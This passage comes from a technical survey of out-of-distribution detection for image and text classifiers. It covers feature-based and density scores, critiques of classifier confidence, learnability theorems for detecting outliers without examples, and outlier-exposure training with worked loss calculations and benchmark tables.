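A nearest-neighbor detector assumes only that outliers fall where training examples are sparse, but it has to store the features of every training example. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 512 features per image, that is 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes. The Mahalanobis score needs ten means and one matrix, about 270,000 numbers.

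Using a network's features does not always improve detection. In the CIFAR-10 comparison from *RankOOD* (2025), the Mahalanobis score has an FPR95 of 52.81% on CIFAR-100 and 25.96% on house numbers, compared with 53.08% and 25.82% for the plain softmax score.

### Changing the training without adding outliers

Developers who can retrain the classifier have more options. Some methods create synthetic outliers from the training data, while others change only the network's outputs or its loss. LogitNorm, which Lu and colleagues list among the methods that use only in-distribution data, holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, so the network can't reduce its loss simply by making the logits larger.

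Generalized ODIN, which Hsu, Shen and colleagues published in 2020, set out to remove a dependence on outliers from an earlier method. That method, ODIN, which its developers tuned on samples of each test distribution, divides the logits by a constant called a temperature and slightly changes each image to increase its top probability. The newer method starts from an identity in probability:

$$p(k\mid \text{in},x)=\frac{p(k,\text{in}\mid x)}{p(\text{in}\mid x)}$$

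Hsu and colleagues gave the network two branches that imitate the ratio. One produces a number *h<sub>k</sub>(x)* for each class, such as the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned class vector. The other produces a single number *g(x)* between 0 and 1. The logits are *f<sub>k</sub>(x)* = *h<sub>k</sub>(x)*/*g(x)*, and training uses the ordinary classification loss. At test time the detector drops the division and uses the largest *h<sub>k</sub>(x)*, or *g(x)* itself, as its score *S*, with low values marking outliers. It first nudges the image in the direction that increases the score:

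$$\hat{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x)\big)$$

The method uses the step size ε that gives the highest average score on held-out in-distribution images, so tuning needs no outliers either. With cosine similarities, the method assumes that an outlier's features point away from every class vector. The probabilistic identity motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the branches learn the quantities in it. Every training image is in-distribution, so *p(in|x)* is effectively 1 throughout the training data, and training gives no signal about where *g(x)* should decrease.

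The original ODIN shows that a score can be unreliable outside the setting where its developers tuned it. Its average FPR95 in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* is 33.06%, better than the softmax score's 40.95%. But in *RankOOD*, its FPR95 on far outliers is 57.62%, much worse than the softmax score's 31.72%.

Shah tested a simpler change, replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each leaf disease. The probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. AUROC rose from 48.2% to 75.1% on cars and from 41.5% to 79.4% on flowers. The classifier's balanced accuracy also rose slightly, from 93.4% to 94.2%. These results come from one dataset with five classes, but the change required only retraining.

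### Density models

A density model ignores the class labels and estimates *p<sub>in</sub>(x)*. PixelCNN++ does this for images by predicting each pixel from the ones before it, then multiplying the predicted probabilities. Its outlier score is bits per pixel, the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixels. Using density as the score amounts to assuming that outliers are uniform noise.

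Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, and it too usually assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 15.8%. They then fine-tuned it for two epochs with outlier exposure, using pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images as proxy outliers. A density model has no class probabilities to flatten, so they used a loss that is zero only if the model needs at least one more bit per pixel to encode the proxy outlier than the in-distribution image.

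| Test outliers | AUROC before exposure | AUROC after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Average over eight sets | 65.8% | 83.7% |

The reversal on house numbers disappeared, but the detector was still poor. When it caught 95% of the house numbers, it also flagged 86.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs, down from 98.8%.

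Language models can fail in the same way. Hofmann and colleagues took a model that summarises one publisher's news and tested it on articles from other publishers. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns its own summary a lower probability, had an AUROC of 41.65% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows with a one-dimensional example that a more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector. In-distribution data follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(2, 1). Scoring inputs by the exact density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model that places the training data far to the left of 0 ranks inputs by *x* and reaches 92.1%, the best possible. In the paper's experiments on real features, gradually replacing the covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis-style model with the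 identity matrix made the model fit ImageNet worse but detect outliers better.

One problem is that density reflects distinctions the user may not care about. Li and colleagues imagine a training set of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will rate a typical dog 100 times less likely than a typical cat. That difference is irrelevant to whether an airplane belongs in the data.

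### Do classifier scores measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues, who published an earlier version of their argument as a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, mainly criticize scores built on a classifier. A classifier that separates cats from dogs does not need to learn what separates both from airplanes. Its features show whether an input has unusual values on the attributes that distinguish the classes, and its logits show how strongly it favors one label, but neither gives the probability that the input came from another distribution.

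A network trained on only three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score, which is computed from these features, had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the error on ImageNet comes from such overlap. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of ImageNet images and of the test outliers. Even the oracle made errors on ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from classes outside ImageNet's usual thousand, and they call these errors irreducible. The Mahalanobis score did considerably worse than the oracle, mainly because it also uses features that are irrelevant to the outliers being tested. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding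 those combinations required the test outliers, and the selection that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs worse.

Logit scores can both reject in-distribution images and accept outliers. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one valid label, so the classifier's confidence in any one label is appropriately low even though the photographs are in-distribution. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers also gave such high confidence to pictures of striped textures that detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three outlier datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of outliers on average.

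Their text experiment is less convincing. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted 95.6% of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, which is about as many as an uninformative score would accept. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and it is reasonable for a good classifier's confidence to stay high.

Li and colleagues also reject several proposed remedies, including outlier exposure. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate uncertainty about a model's parameters, which outliers are supposed to increase. With unlimited in-distribution data, this uncertainty would vanish even though outliers would still exist. In their experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

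*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to the argument with supporting evidence. Across 19 settings with images, documents or text, a linear classifier trained with outlier labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it. For one held-out class of newsgroup posts, about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 88.2% and the detectors without labels 51% to 60%. *MOOD* (2026) applies a similar test to models that predict the properties of materials. On two of five tasks, the classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of about 60%, nearly 8 points above the average detector. On the other three it stayed at about 50%, so it could detect no outlier signal in the features, and a better scoring method on the same features would probably not have helped.

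The central claim is sound because it follows from the density ratio, which in-distribution data alone can't provide. But "irreducible" is too strong. The oracle applies a linear rule to one layer, and a different rule or an earlier layer may provide more information. In *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026), the overlap between outliers and CIFAR-10 increased at the network's final layer. Adding information about how features change from layer to layer lowered FPR95 in 150 of 160 comparisons with a variant of the Mahalanobis score. Not all detectors confuse outliers with inputs whose labels are uncertain, either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compares 21 detectors on 56 models, found that two detectors that use richer feature information separated outliers from misclassified ImageNet images almost as well as from correctly classified ones.

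### What pretrained encoders add

Many current detectors start from an encoder pretrained on a huge collection of images or text. The builder may fit the detector to CIFAR-10 alone, but an encoder trained on web pictures has very probably processed pictures of house numbers. This differs from outlier exposure, because nobody marked those pictures as outliers or trained the encoder to be uncertain about them. Still, the encoder may have learned features that distinguish house numbers from trucks and frogs, which it could not have learned from CIFAR-10.

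Li and colleagues found direct evidence of this effect among 54 ImageNet models. The images in ImageNet-OOD come from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K. For models pretrained on that collection and then fine-tuned on the usual thousand classes, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply, while classification accuracy hardly changed. A builder usually can't check for such an overlap in encoders trained on billions of web images, so a result "without outliers" means only that the detector's own training used none.

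Scaling up improves detection, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score missed 83.2% of outliers with a small ResNet-18 and 56.2% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large encoder pretrained without labels. Even with the large encoder's features, the oracle's error remained above 5%.

Training on a narrow task can also discard information a model learned in pretraining. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) considers datasets from a single domain, such as X-rays. When every training image is an X-ray, recognizing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help a model tell diseases apart. The paper offers a proof that an ideally compressed representation would retain no information about the domain. Shah's leaf classifier fits this pattern, since it started from ImageNet weights but its scores separated cars from leaves at about chance level.

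Keeping the general features is enough to detect only the easier outliers, which come from other domains. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) uses a teacher network to guide the training of single-domain classifiers. A Mahalanobis score on the teacher's features alone had an FPR95 of 1.09% on outliers from other domains but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain.

### Recent results with no added outliers

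The hardest recent image benchmark for these detectors may be *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set. It tests 21 post-hoc scores on eight encoders, including the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, every combination of score and encoder also accepted most of the outliers. Scores from the Mahalanobis family did best on six of the eight encoders, usually with normalised features, but their lead was small, at 2.8 points on DINOv3.

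CLIP needs a slightly different score, because it classifies an image by comparing its vector *v* with a vector *t<sub>k</sub>* for the name of each class. The standard method, maximum concept matching, applies a softmax to the cosine similarities:

$$s(x)=1-\max_k\frac{e^{\cos(v,t_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,t_j)/\tau}}$$

τ is a temperature, and the score assumes that an outlier matches no class name much better than the others. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 23.9% for this score on ImageNet-54 with plain CLIP, against 46.1% for energy. Energy includes the overall level of the similarities, which the softmax removes, and including it apparently made detection worse.

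On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a variant that also compares individual image patches with the class names was the best of seven logit scores on four of eight vision-language models. Adding a vocabulary of words for things outside the known classes beat the best logit score on six of the eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. This method needs no outlier images, but the added words describe possible outliers, so it is no longer purely in-distribution.

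In text, a better score can matter more than a better encoder. A language model produces one vector per token, and the usual Mahalanobis score first averages them, which can hide the difference between ordinary sequences and outliers. In an example from Hofmann and colleagues, ordinary sequences contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while outliers contain one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of sequence average to about (0, 0). Their method, AP-OOD, uses weighted averages instead and learns from ordinary text which tokens to emphasise. With equal weights and as many learned directions as features, it reduces to the Mahalanobis score.

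One test of AP-OOD used PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on the XSUM news dataset, with four other collections of articles, posts and chats as outliers. Without any training outliers, the average FPR95 on the input texts was 60.56% for nearest neighbours, 39.69% for Mahalanobis and 4.67% for AP-OOD. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles alone, it fell from 92.16% with Mahalanobis to 12.88% with AP-OOD. The encoder already contained the necessary information, but averaging discarded it. The improvement was smaller in English–French translation, where AP-OOD lowered the best previous FPR95 from 77.08% to 70.37%.

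## What theory guarantees when no outliers are seen

Every score in the previous section works only if outliers behave as its designer assumed. Several groups have proved that, in general, neither more in-distribution data nor a better algorithm can remove the need for such an assumption. They have also worked out which restrictions on the outliers are enough for a guarantee.

### What it means to learn the task

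A supervised task is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error, given enough training examples. The usual definition assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Without example outliers, the algorithm trains only on in-distribution data and returns a rule that accepts or flags each input, but the rule is tested on a mixture that also contains outliers.

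Let *D<sub>in</sub>* and *D<sub>out</sub>* be the distributions of in-distribution data and outliers, and let π be the share of outliers among test inputs. The error of a rule *h* is

$$R(h)=(1-\pi)\,P_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}(h\text{ flags }x)+\pi\,P_{x\sim D_{\text{out}}}(h\text{ accepts }x)$$

The algorithm is given a set of possible pairs (*D<sub>in</sub>*, *D<sub>out</sub>*), but not which of them it faces. All of the builder's assumptions about outliers go into the choice of this set.

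Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of learnability. The task is uniformly learnable if, for every tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size *N*(ε, δ) that works for every pair in the set. With that many samples, the algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that satisfies

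$$R(h)\le\inf_{h'}R(h')+\varepsilon$$

where the infimum is the lowest error that the available rules can approach. Non-uniform learnability drops the fixed sample size. The algorithm may keep drawing samples until it decides to stop, and some pairs may take far longer than others, as long as it always stops eventually.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the in-distribution data are uniform on [0, 1] and half of all test inputs are outliers. Consider two possible cases, with outliers uniform on [2, 3] or on [0.5, 1]. A sensible rule accepts inputs between 0 and 0.5 and flags everything outside [0, 1], so the only open question is whether to flag inputs between 0.5 and 1.

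| Decision on [0.5, 1] | Error if outliers are on [2, 3] | Error if outliers are on [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flag | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Flagging adds 0.25 of avoidable loss if the outliers are on [2, 3], and accepting adds the same amount if they are on [0.5, 1]. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm cannot adapt its decision to where the outliers are.

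Accepting only part of [0.5, 1] doesn't help. Let *a* be the share of [0.5, 1] that the algorithm accepts, averaged over all the samples it might draw. Its expected excess error is at least 0.25(1 − *a*) in one world and 0.25*a* in the other. These bounds add up to 0.25, so the expected excess is at least 0.125 in at least one world, however many samples the algorithm draws. The task is therefore not learnable if the set of possible pairs contains both worlds.

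A detector that only ranks inputs avoids this dilemma. If it ranks [2, 3] as most outlying, then [0.5, 1], then the rest, it has the best possible AUROC in both worlds, 100% and 75%. But in a third possible world, the outliers are uniform on [0, 0.5]. An equal mixture of outliers from [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] has exactly the distribution of the in-distribution data, so any score has an average AUROC of 50% over the two. It therefore does no better than chance on at least one of them, although a detector built for either would reach 75%. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved more generally, in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which outlier distributions are relevant.

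Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance, as most builders do, doesn't restore the guarantee either. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) studied rules that must accept a minimum share of in-distribution data and should reject both outliers and likely misclassifications. The best rule scores each input by adding the expected loss of the classifier's prediction to a multiple of the density ratio *p<sub>out</sub>(x)/p<sub>in</sub>(x)*. They proved that no algorithm can learn such a rule from in-distribution data alone unless it makes assumptions about the distributions, and they proposed also using an unlabelled mixture that contains outliers.

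### When the two distributions overlap, and when they do not

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat the share of outliers among test inputs as unknown, since the training data doesn't reveal it. Overlap between the distributions is then harmful even if the builder knows exactly where outliers fall. Suppose outliers are known to be uniform on [0.5, 1], and half of the in-distribution data also falls there. If half of all test inputs are outliers, flagging that interval is best. If only a fifth are, accepting it is better, because 40% of all test inputs are in-distribution points in the interval and only 20% are outliers.

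This example violates a condition that Fang and colleagues prove necessary for learnability. Writing *R<sub>in</sub>* for the error on in-distribution data and *R<sub>out</sub>* for the error on outliers, the condition is

$$\inf_h R(h)=(1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h)+\pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every share π. The right-hand side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on in-distribution data and flagging everything makes none on outliers. But no single rule does both, and with half the inputs outliers the left-hand side is 0.25. Fang and colleagues conclude that if any pair of distributions is possible, the task is not learnable with any class of rules that contains at least two different ways of accepting and flagging inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that a known share can make some overlapping cases learnable.

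Even if the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, meaning roughly that their data fall in regions that don't overlap, outlier detection can be unlearnable. A perfect rule exists for every such pair of distributions, but learning it can still be impossible. Fang and colleagues measure the complexity of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of accepting and flagging. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning, and neural networks of a fixed size normally have one. But a class with finite VC dimension still can't learn outlier detection under disjoint supports if it can flag any given input and contains rules that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. A similar theorem holds for AUROC.

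Three kinds of restriction restore learnability in their analysis. One is a finite number of possible inputs, combined with a sufficiently large network. The number of possible digital images is technically finite, but too large for this guarantee to be of practical use. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10<sup>7,398</sup> different images.

Another restriction is to assume a finite list of possible in-distribution datasets. For bounded inputs, the task is then learnable if and only if the rules satisfy a compatibility condition. This condition requires that, for each in-distribution dataset, a single rule is nearly the best possible both on that data and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. In the two-worlds example, the list has one entry, but compatibility fails because the best rule for in-distribution data accepts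 [0.5, 1] and the best rule for outliers flags it. The finite list lets the algorithm work out which dataset it was trained on, and compatibility guarantees that some rule for that dataset is also nearly the best possible on the unseen outliers.

The remaining restriction requires an equal mixture of in-distribution data and outliers to have a density between fixed positive limits everywhere in a known region of finite size. The task is then learnable if the class of rules is not too complex and contains a perfect rule for every allowed pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions. Under these limits, outliers can't all concentrate on one input, and any part of the region without in-distribution data must contain outliers, so an absence of training examples is informative. If the region is the space of all possible pixel values, however, the lower limit would make television static a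 common outlier, which is similar to the uniform-noise assumption behind density scores.

### Accepting only what cannot be an outlier

Garov and Chaudhuri show why disjoint supports alone are too weak, even for non-uniform learning. Suppose the in-distribution data are uniform either on [0, 1] or on [0, 1] minus a tiny gap, and in the second case every outlier has the same value inside the gap. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, so the algorithm cannot tell a small enough real gap from one of these. If it accepts a typical point with probability *a*, its error is at least about π*a* when that point is the outlier, and at least (1 − π)(1 − *a*) when there is no real gap. The larger bound is smallest at *a* = 1 − π, where both equal π(1 − π).

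No algorithm can guarantee an expected error below this value. The limit is 25% if half of all inputs are outliers and 0.99% if one in a hundred is, which is barely better than the 1% error from accepting every input. The result also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues, because it holds even for a class of rules with VC dimension 1, where each rule flags a single number.

For more restricted sets of pairs, Garov and Chaudhuri propose a cautious learner:

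1. Draw samples of in-distribution data.
2. List every pair of distributions in the set whose in-distribution support contains all the samples.
3. For each pair on the list, mark the region where its outliers can fall.
4. Accept an input only if it lies outside all the marked regions.

The true pair is always on the list, so the learner never accepts an outlier. All its errors are false alarms, and it succeeds exactly when these become rare as the sample grows.

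Suppose the builder knows that outliers are more than 0.1 away from the in-distribution support. The procedure then accepts every input within 0.1 of a sample. With samples at 0.2, 0.25 and 0.6, it accepts [0.1, 0.35] and [0.5, 0.7], so if the data are uniform on [0, 1], it wrongly flags 55% of them. Adding samples at 0.42 and 0.9 lowers this to 20%. The detector uses a nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 1 on unscaled inputs, and its threshold is the minimum distance. Fang and colleagues also note that nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible error when outliers keep a minimum distance, provided that the input space is closed and bounded and the ordinary classes are learnable.

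A minimum distance between in-distribution data and outliers makes the task non-uniformly learnable, meaning that a learner can succeed on every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions, but no single sample size works for all pairs. This is because the in-distribution data may form any number of separate clusters. If the data are spread evenly over 1,000 distant clusters, 100 samples cover at most 100 of them, and the learner wrongly flags at least 90% of ordinary inputs as outliers. But the learner can measure its false-alarm rate on fresh in-distribution samples and keep collecting data until the rate is low enough.

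If the in-distribution data also fit within a known diameter *r*, the task becomes uniformly learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri divide the space into at most *M* = (2√*n* · *r*/τ)<sup>*n*</sup> small cubes, where *n* is the number of dimensions and τ is the minimum distance. One sample in a cube is enough for the learner to accept the whole cube. The probability of missing any cube that contains at least ε/*M* of the data is no more than *M e*<sup>−ε*N*/*M*</sup>, so it is enough to draw

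$$N=\frac{M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

samples. With *r* ten times τ and ε and δ both 5%, that is about 2,400 samples in one dimension, 155,000 in two and 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in ten. These are upper bounds, but the growth with dimension is exponential.

Smooth densities can replace the minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri require a density *f* that is Hölder continuous, which limits how fast it can change:

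$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

If the outlier density is smooth and the supports are disjoint, the density must rise gradually from zero at the edge of the in-distribution data. In one dimension, with *C* = γ = 1, an interval of width 0.1 just beyond the edge contains at most 0.5% of the outliers. The learner can therefore accept small regions around its samples with little risk of accepting outliers. If the in-distribution density is smooth instead, the learner accepts regions where samples are dense and rejects the sparse edge.

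Assuming that the support is convex gives weaker results. A support is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can safely accept the convex hull of its samples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the lowest sample to the highest. In two dimensions, the procedure fails when the data lie almost entirely on the rim of a disc, because the hull is a polygon that touches the rim only at the samples. Requiring the data to have a density excludes this case. Convexity is implausible for photographs, because the pixel-by-pixel average of a truck photograph and a frog photograph would have to be an acceptable image, even though it belongs to none of the ten classes.

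| Assumption, besides disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outliers keep a known minimum distance | Yes | If the in-distribution data have a known maximum diameter |
| Either density is smooth, with known constants | Yes | If the in-distribution data have a known maximum diameter |
| Convex in-distribution support | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
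| Convex in-distribution support with a density | Yes | Only in one dimension |

### What labelled outliers change

Once a person has labelled a sample of the test mixture, outlier detection becomes ordinary binary classification. Suppose the builder has *m* candidate rules and *n* labelled inputs. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality applied to every rule, the measured error of each rule lies within

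$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 rules, 10,000 inputs and δ = 5%, this margin is 2.3 percentage points. The rule with the fewest mistakes is therefore at most 4.6 points worse than the best of the 1,000. The bound requires no minimum distance, smooth density or convex support, and it holds even if the distributions overlap.

The guarantee covers only the outlier distribution in the sample. A builder with labelled outliers from [2, 3] will choose a rule that accepts [0, 1], and this rule will miss every outlier if they later come from [0.5, 1]. Error bounds for proxy outliers need a further assumption relating the proxies to the test outliers. Unlabelled deployment samples do not always reveal whether outliers are present, since *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs a harmless drift and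 a contamination by outliers that produce identical unlabelled data.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast for text. Their detector sees a growing list of true statements and has to decide whether a language model ever produces a false one. For example, if statements are numbers, and the true ones are either all the numbers or some finite set, a detector that has seen 1 to 100 cannot tell whether 101 is true. The same problem recurs however many numbers it sees. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true statements alone is impossible for most collections of possible truths, but possible for every countable collection if the detector also receives labelled false statements. The positive result requires every possible statement to appear eventually with a correct label, which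 is much more than a sample of proxy outliers provides in practice.

### How far the theorems apply to images and text

None of these impossibility theorems implies that a particular detector will fail on a particular dataset. They rule out a guarantee that covers every pair in a set, and a single bad pair is enough to break such a guarantee. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the density score failed on narrow outliers but was still useful to a builder who expected shifted ones.

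Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice partly because benchmarks have convenient properties and nobody chooses the outliers to defeat the detector. A photo app user is unlikely to upload the single outlier hidden in a tiny gap, but such outliers matter more in security, where an attacker can search for an input that the detector accepts. They propose studying average rather than worst-case error, and they acknowledge that their positive results fall short of explaining the success of real detectors.

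The theory matches the gap between near and far outliers. Fang and colleagues associate far benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits, with a minimum distance between the supports. They suggest that near benchmarks, such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, may involve overlap, and they leave open whether near detection is feasible. Overlap is plausible for CIFAR-100's pickup trucks. But a minimum distance between two sets of images would not by itself explain good detection with 50,000 training images, because the sample size in the bound grows quickly with dimension.

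Much therefore depends on the features. Two classes of images that never overlap as pixels can overlap in a network's feature space, as dogs and cats did in the three-class network of Li and colleagues, and a detector that uses only those features faces the overlapping case. A good encoder can instead place outliers far from in-distribution data, in a space where the in-distribution data vary in only a few directions. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved guarantees for a detector called GEM. Garov and Chaudhuri describe these guarantees as applying to mixtures of Gaussian distributions. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, GEM improved FPR95 by 16.57% over a competitive detector. The proof covers real images only as far as their features fit the Gaussian model. With only in-distribution data, the builder can check whether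 the features of trucks and frogs form Gaussian clusters, but not where the features of unseen outliers will fall.

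## Training with a proxy outlier dataset

Outlier exposure changes the classifier's features by adding a large collection of unrelated photographs to its training data.

### The procedure

Hendrycks and colleagues normally started with a finished classifier and fine-tuned it. For CIFAR-10, the steps are:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set).
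2. Delete from the proxy collection every image that also appears in the in-distribution data or among the test outliers.
3. Draw a batch of labelled CIFAR-10 photographs and a batch of proxy outliers.
4. Calculate the usual classification loss on the photographs. On the outliers, calculate the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's probabilities, multiply it by a weight λ, and add it to the classification loss.
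5. Update all the network's weights to reduce the total, then return to step 3. Continue for 10 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the original 0.1.
6. Use the softmax score, and set the threshold on held-out CIFAR-10 photographs as usual.

With *K* classes, the loss in step 4 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{proxy}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

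Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. To choose these values without looking at the test outliers, they made validation outliers from noise and from training images they had corrupted, for example by averaging two photographs, shuffling sixteen patches of one photograph, or inverting its colours. They kept λ low enough that classification accuracy barely changed. If some classes are much more common than others, the target for outliers can be the class frequencies instead of 1/*K*.

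Fine-tuning takes little compute. Bitterwolf and colleagues followed the same schedule and used outlier batches twice as large as the in-distribution batches. At that ratio, ten epochs on CIFAR-10 cover 500,000 photographs and a million outliers, compared with 5 million photographs in the original training. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured 14.1 seconds per epoch for a similar run, or less than two and a half minutes in total.

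Training with outliers from the first epoch takes longer than fine-tuning with them but can work better. In the 2018 experiments, the plain CIFAR-10 classifier had a classification error of 5.16% and an average FPR95 of 34.94%. Fine-tuning with outliers changed these to 5.27% and 9.50%, while training from scratch with them gave 4.26% and 6.15%.

### One training step in numbers

Suppose the network gives a CIFAR-10 frog a probability of 0.90 for the correct class. The loss for that photograph is −log 0.90 = 0.105. The proxy outlier is a picture of a bicycle, and the network gives it 0.82 for "frog" and 0.02 for each of the other nine classes. Its loss is

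$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\left(\log 0.82+9\log 0.02\right)=3.54$$

With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.105 + 0.5 × 3.54 = 1.88. If later training changes the bicycle's probabilities to 0.28 for "frog" and 0.08 for each other class, the outlier loss falls to 2.40 and the total to 1.31. The outlier loss cannot fall below log 10 = 2.30, its value when all ten probabilities are 0.1.

The slope of the outlier loss with respect to logit *k* is *p<sub>k</sub>* − 1/*K*. For the original bicycle prediction, the slope is 0.72 for "frog" and −0.08 for each other class, so training lowers the frog logit and raises the other nine. The ten slopes sum to zero, so the loss flattens the logits without pushing their average up or down.

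The network uses the same weights for frogs, which it is trained to classify, and bicycles, which serve as example outliers. Training it to make flatter predictions on bicycles therefore also tends to flatten its predictions on frogs, which the classification loss penalises. The network can reduce both losses only by learning features that distinguish frogs from bicycles. The builder hopes these features will also help it detect outliers that were not in the training data, such as house numbers.

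### Energy margins and background classes

Energy training draws the same two batches but replaces the uniform target with the two squared energy penalties. Suppose the margins are −10 for in-distribution data and −4 for outliers. A frog with an energy of −8 then has a penalty of 2² = 4, and a bicycle with an energy of −9 has a penalty of 5² = 25. A bicycle at −3 has no penalty. After fine-tuning, the energy is the score. The method has more settings than outlier exposure because the builder must choose two margins as well as a weight.

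With a background class, training is ordinary classification with eleven classes. If the model gives the bicycle a background probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Hendrycks and colleagues found that using a background class was less effective than training for uniform predictions, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference when they trained both methods the same way.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tried a separate output that shares all but the last layer with the classifier and learns only whether an image is in-distribution. This output can learn from in-distribution images without class labels. When only a tenth of the in-distribution images had class labels, it worked better than outlier exposure.

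Li and colleagues argue that a background class catches only outliers similar to the ones it was built from. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class. The network recognised bottles and cans as background but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The experiment illustrates the risk, but it used only two kinds of background object, so it is weak evidence of how a background class built from thousands would perform.

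### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers for five image datasets. They used 80 Million Tiny Images as the proxy dataset for the first three datasets below, and ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, for the other two. They removed every image from ImageNet-22K that is also in the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. Each figure is an average over eight or nine sets of test outliers and ten runs. Outliers are the positive class, so FPR95 measures false alarms.

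| In-distribution data | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Training with proxy outliers reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on house numbers from 28.8% to 4.8%. The proxy outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. For instance, training the house-number classifier with web photographs as outliers improved its detection of icons and emojis, reducing FPR95 from 11.4% to 0.3%.

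Gains on near outliers were much smaller than the average gains. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. The scene classifier did not improve on scenes from 69 new categories, where FPR95 was 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after. ImageNet-22K mostly shows objects, so the network probably learned to tell scenes from objects but not familiar scenes from new ones.

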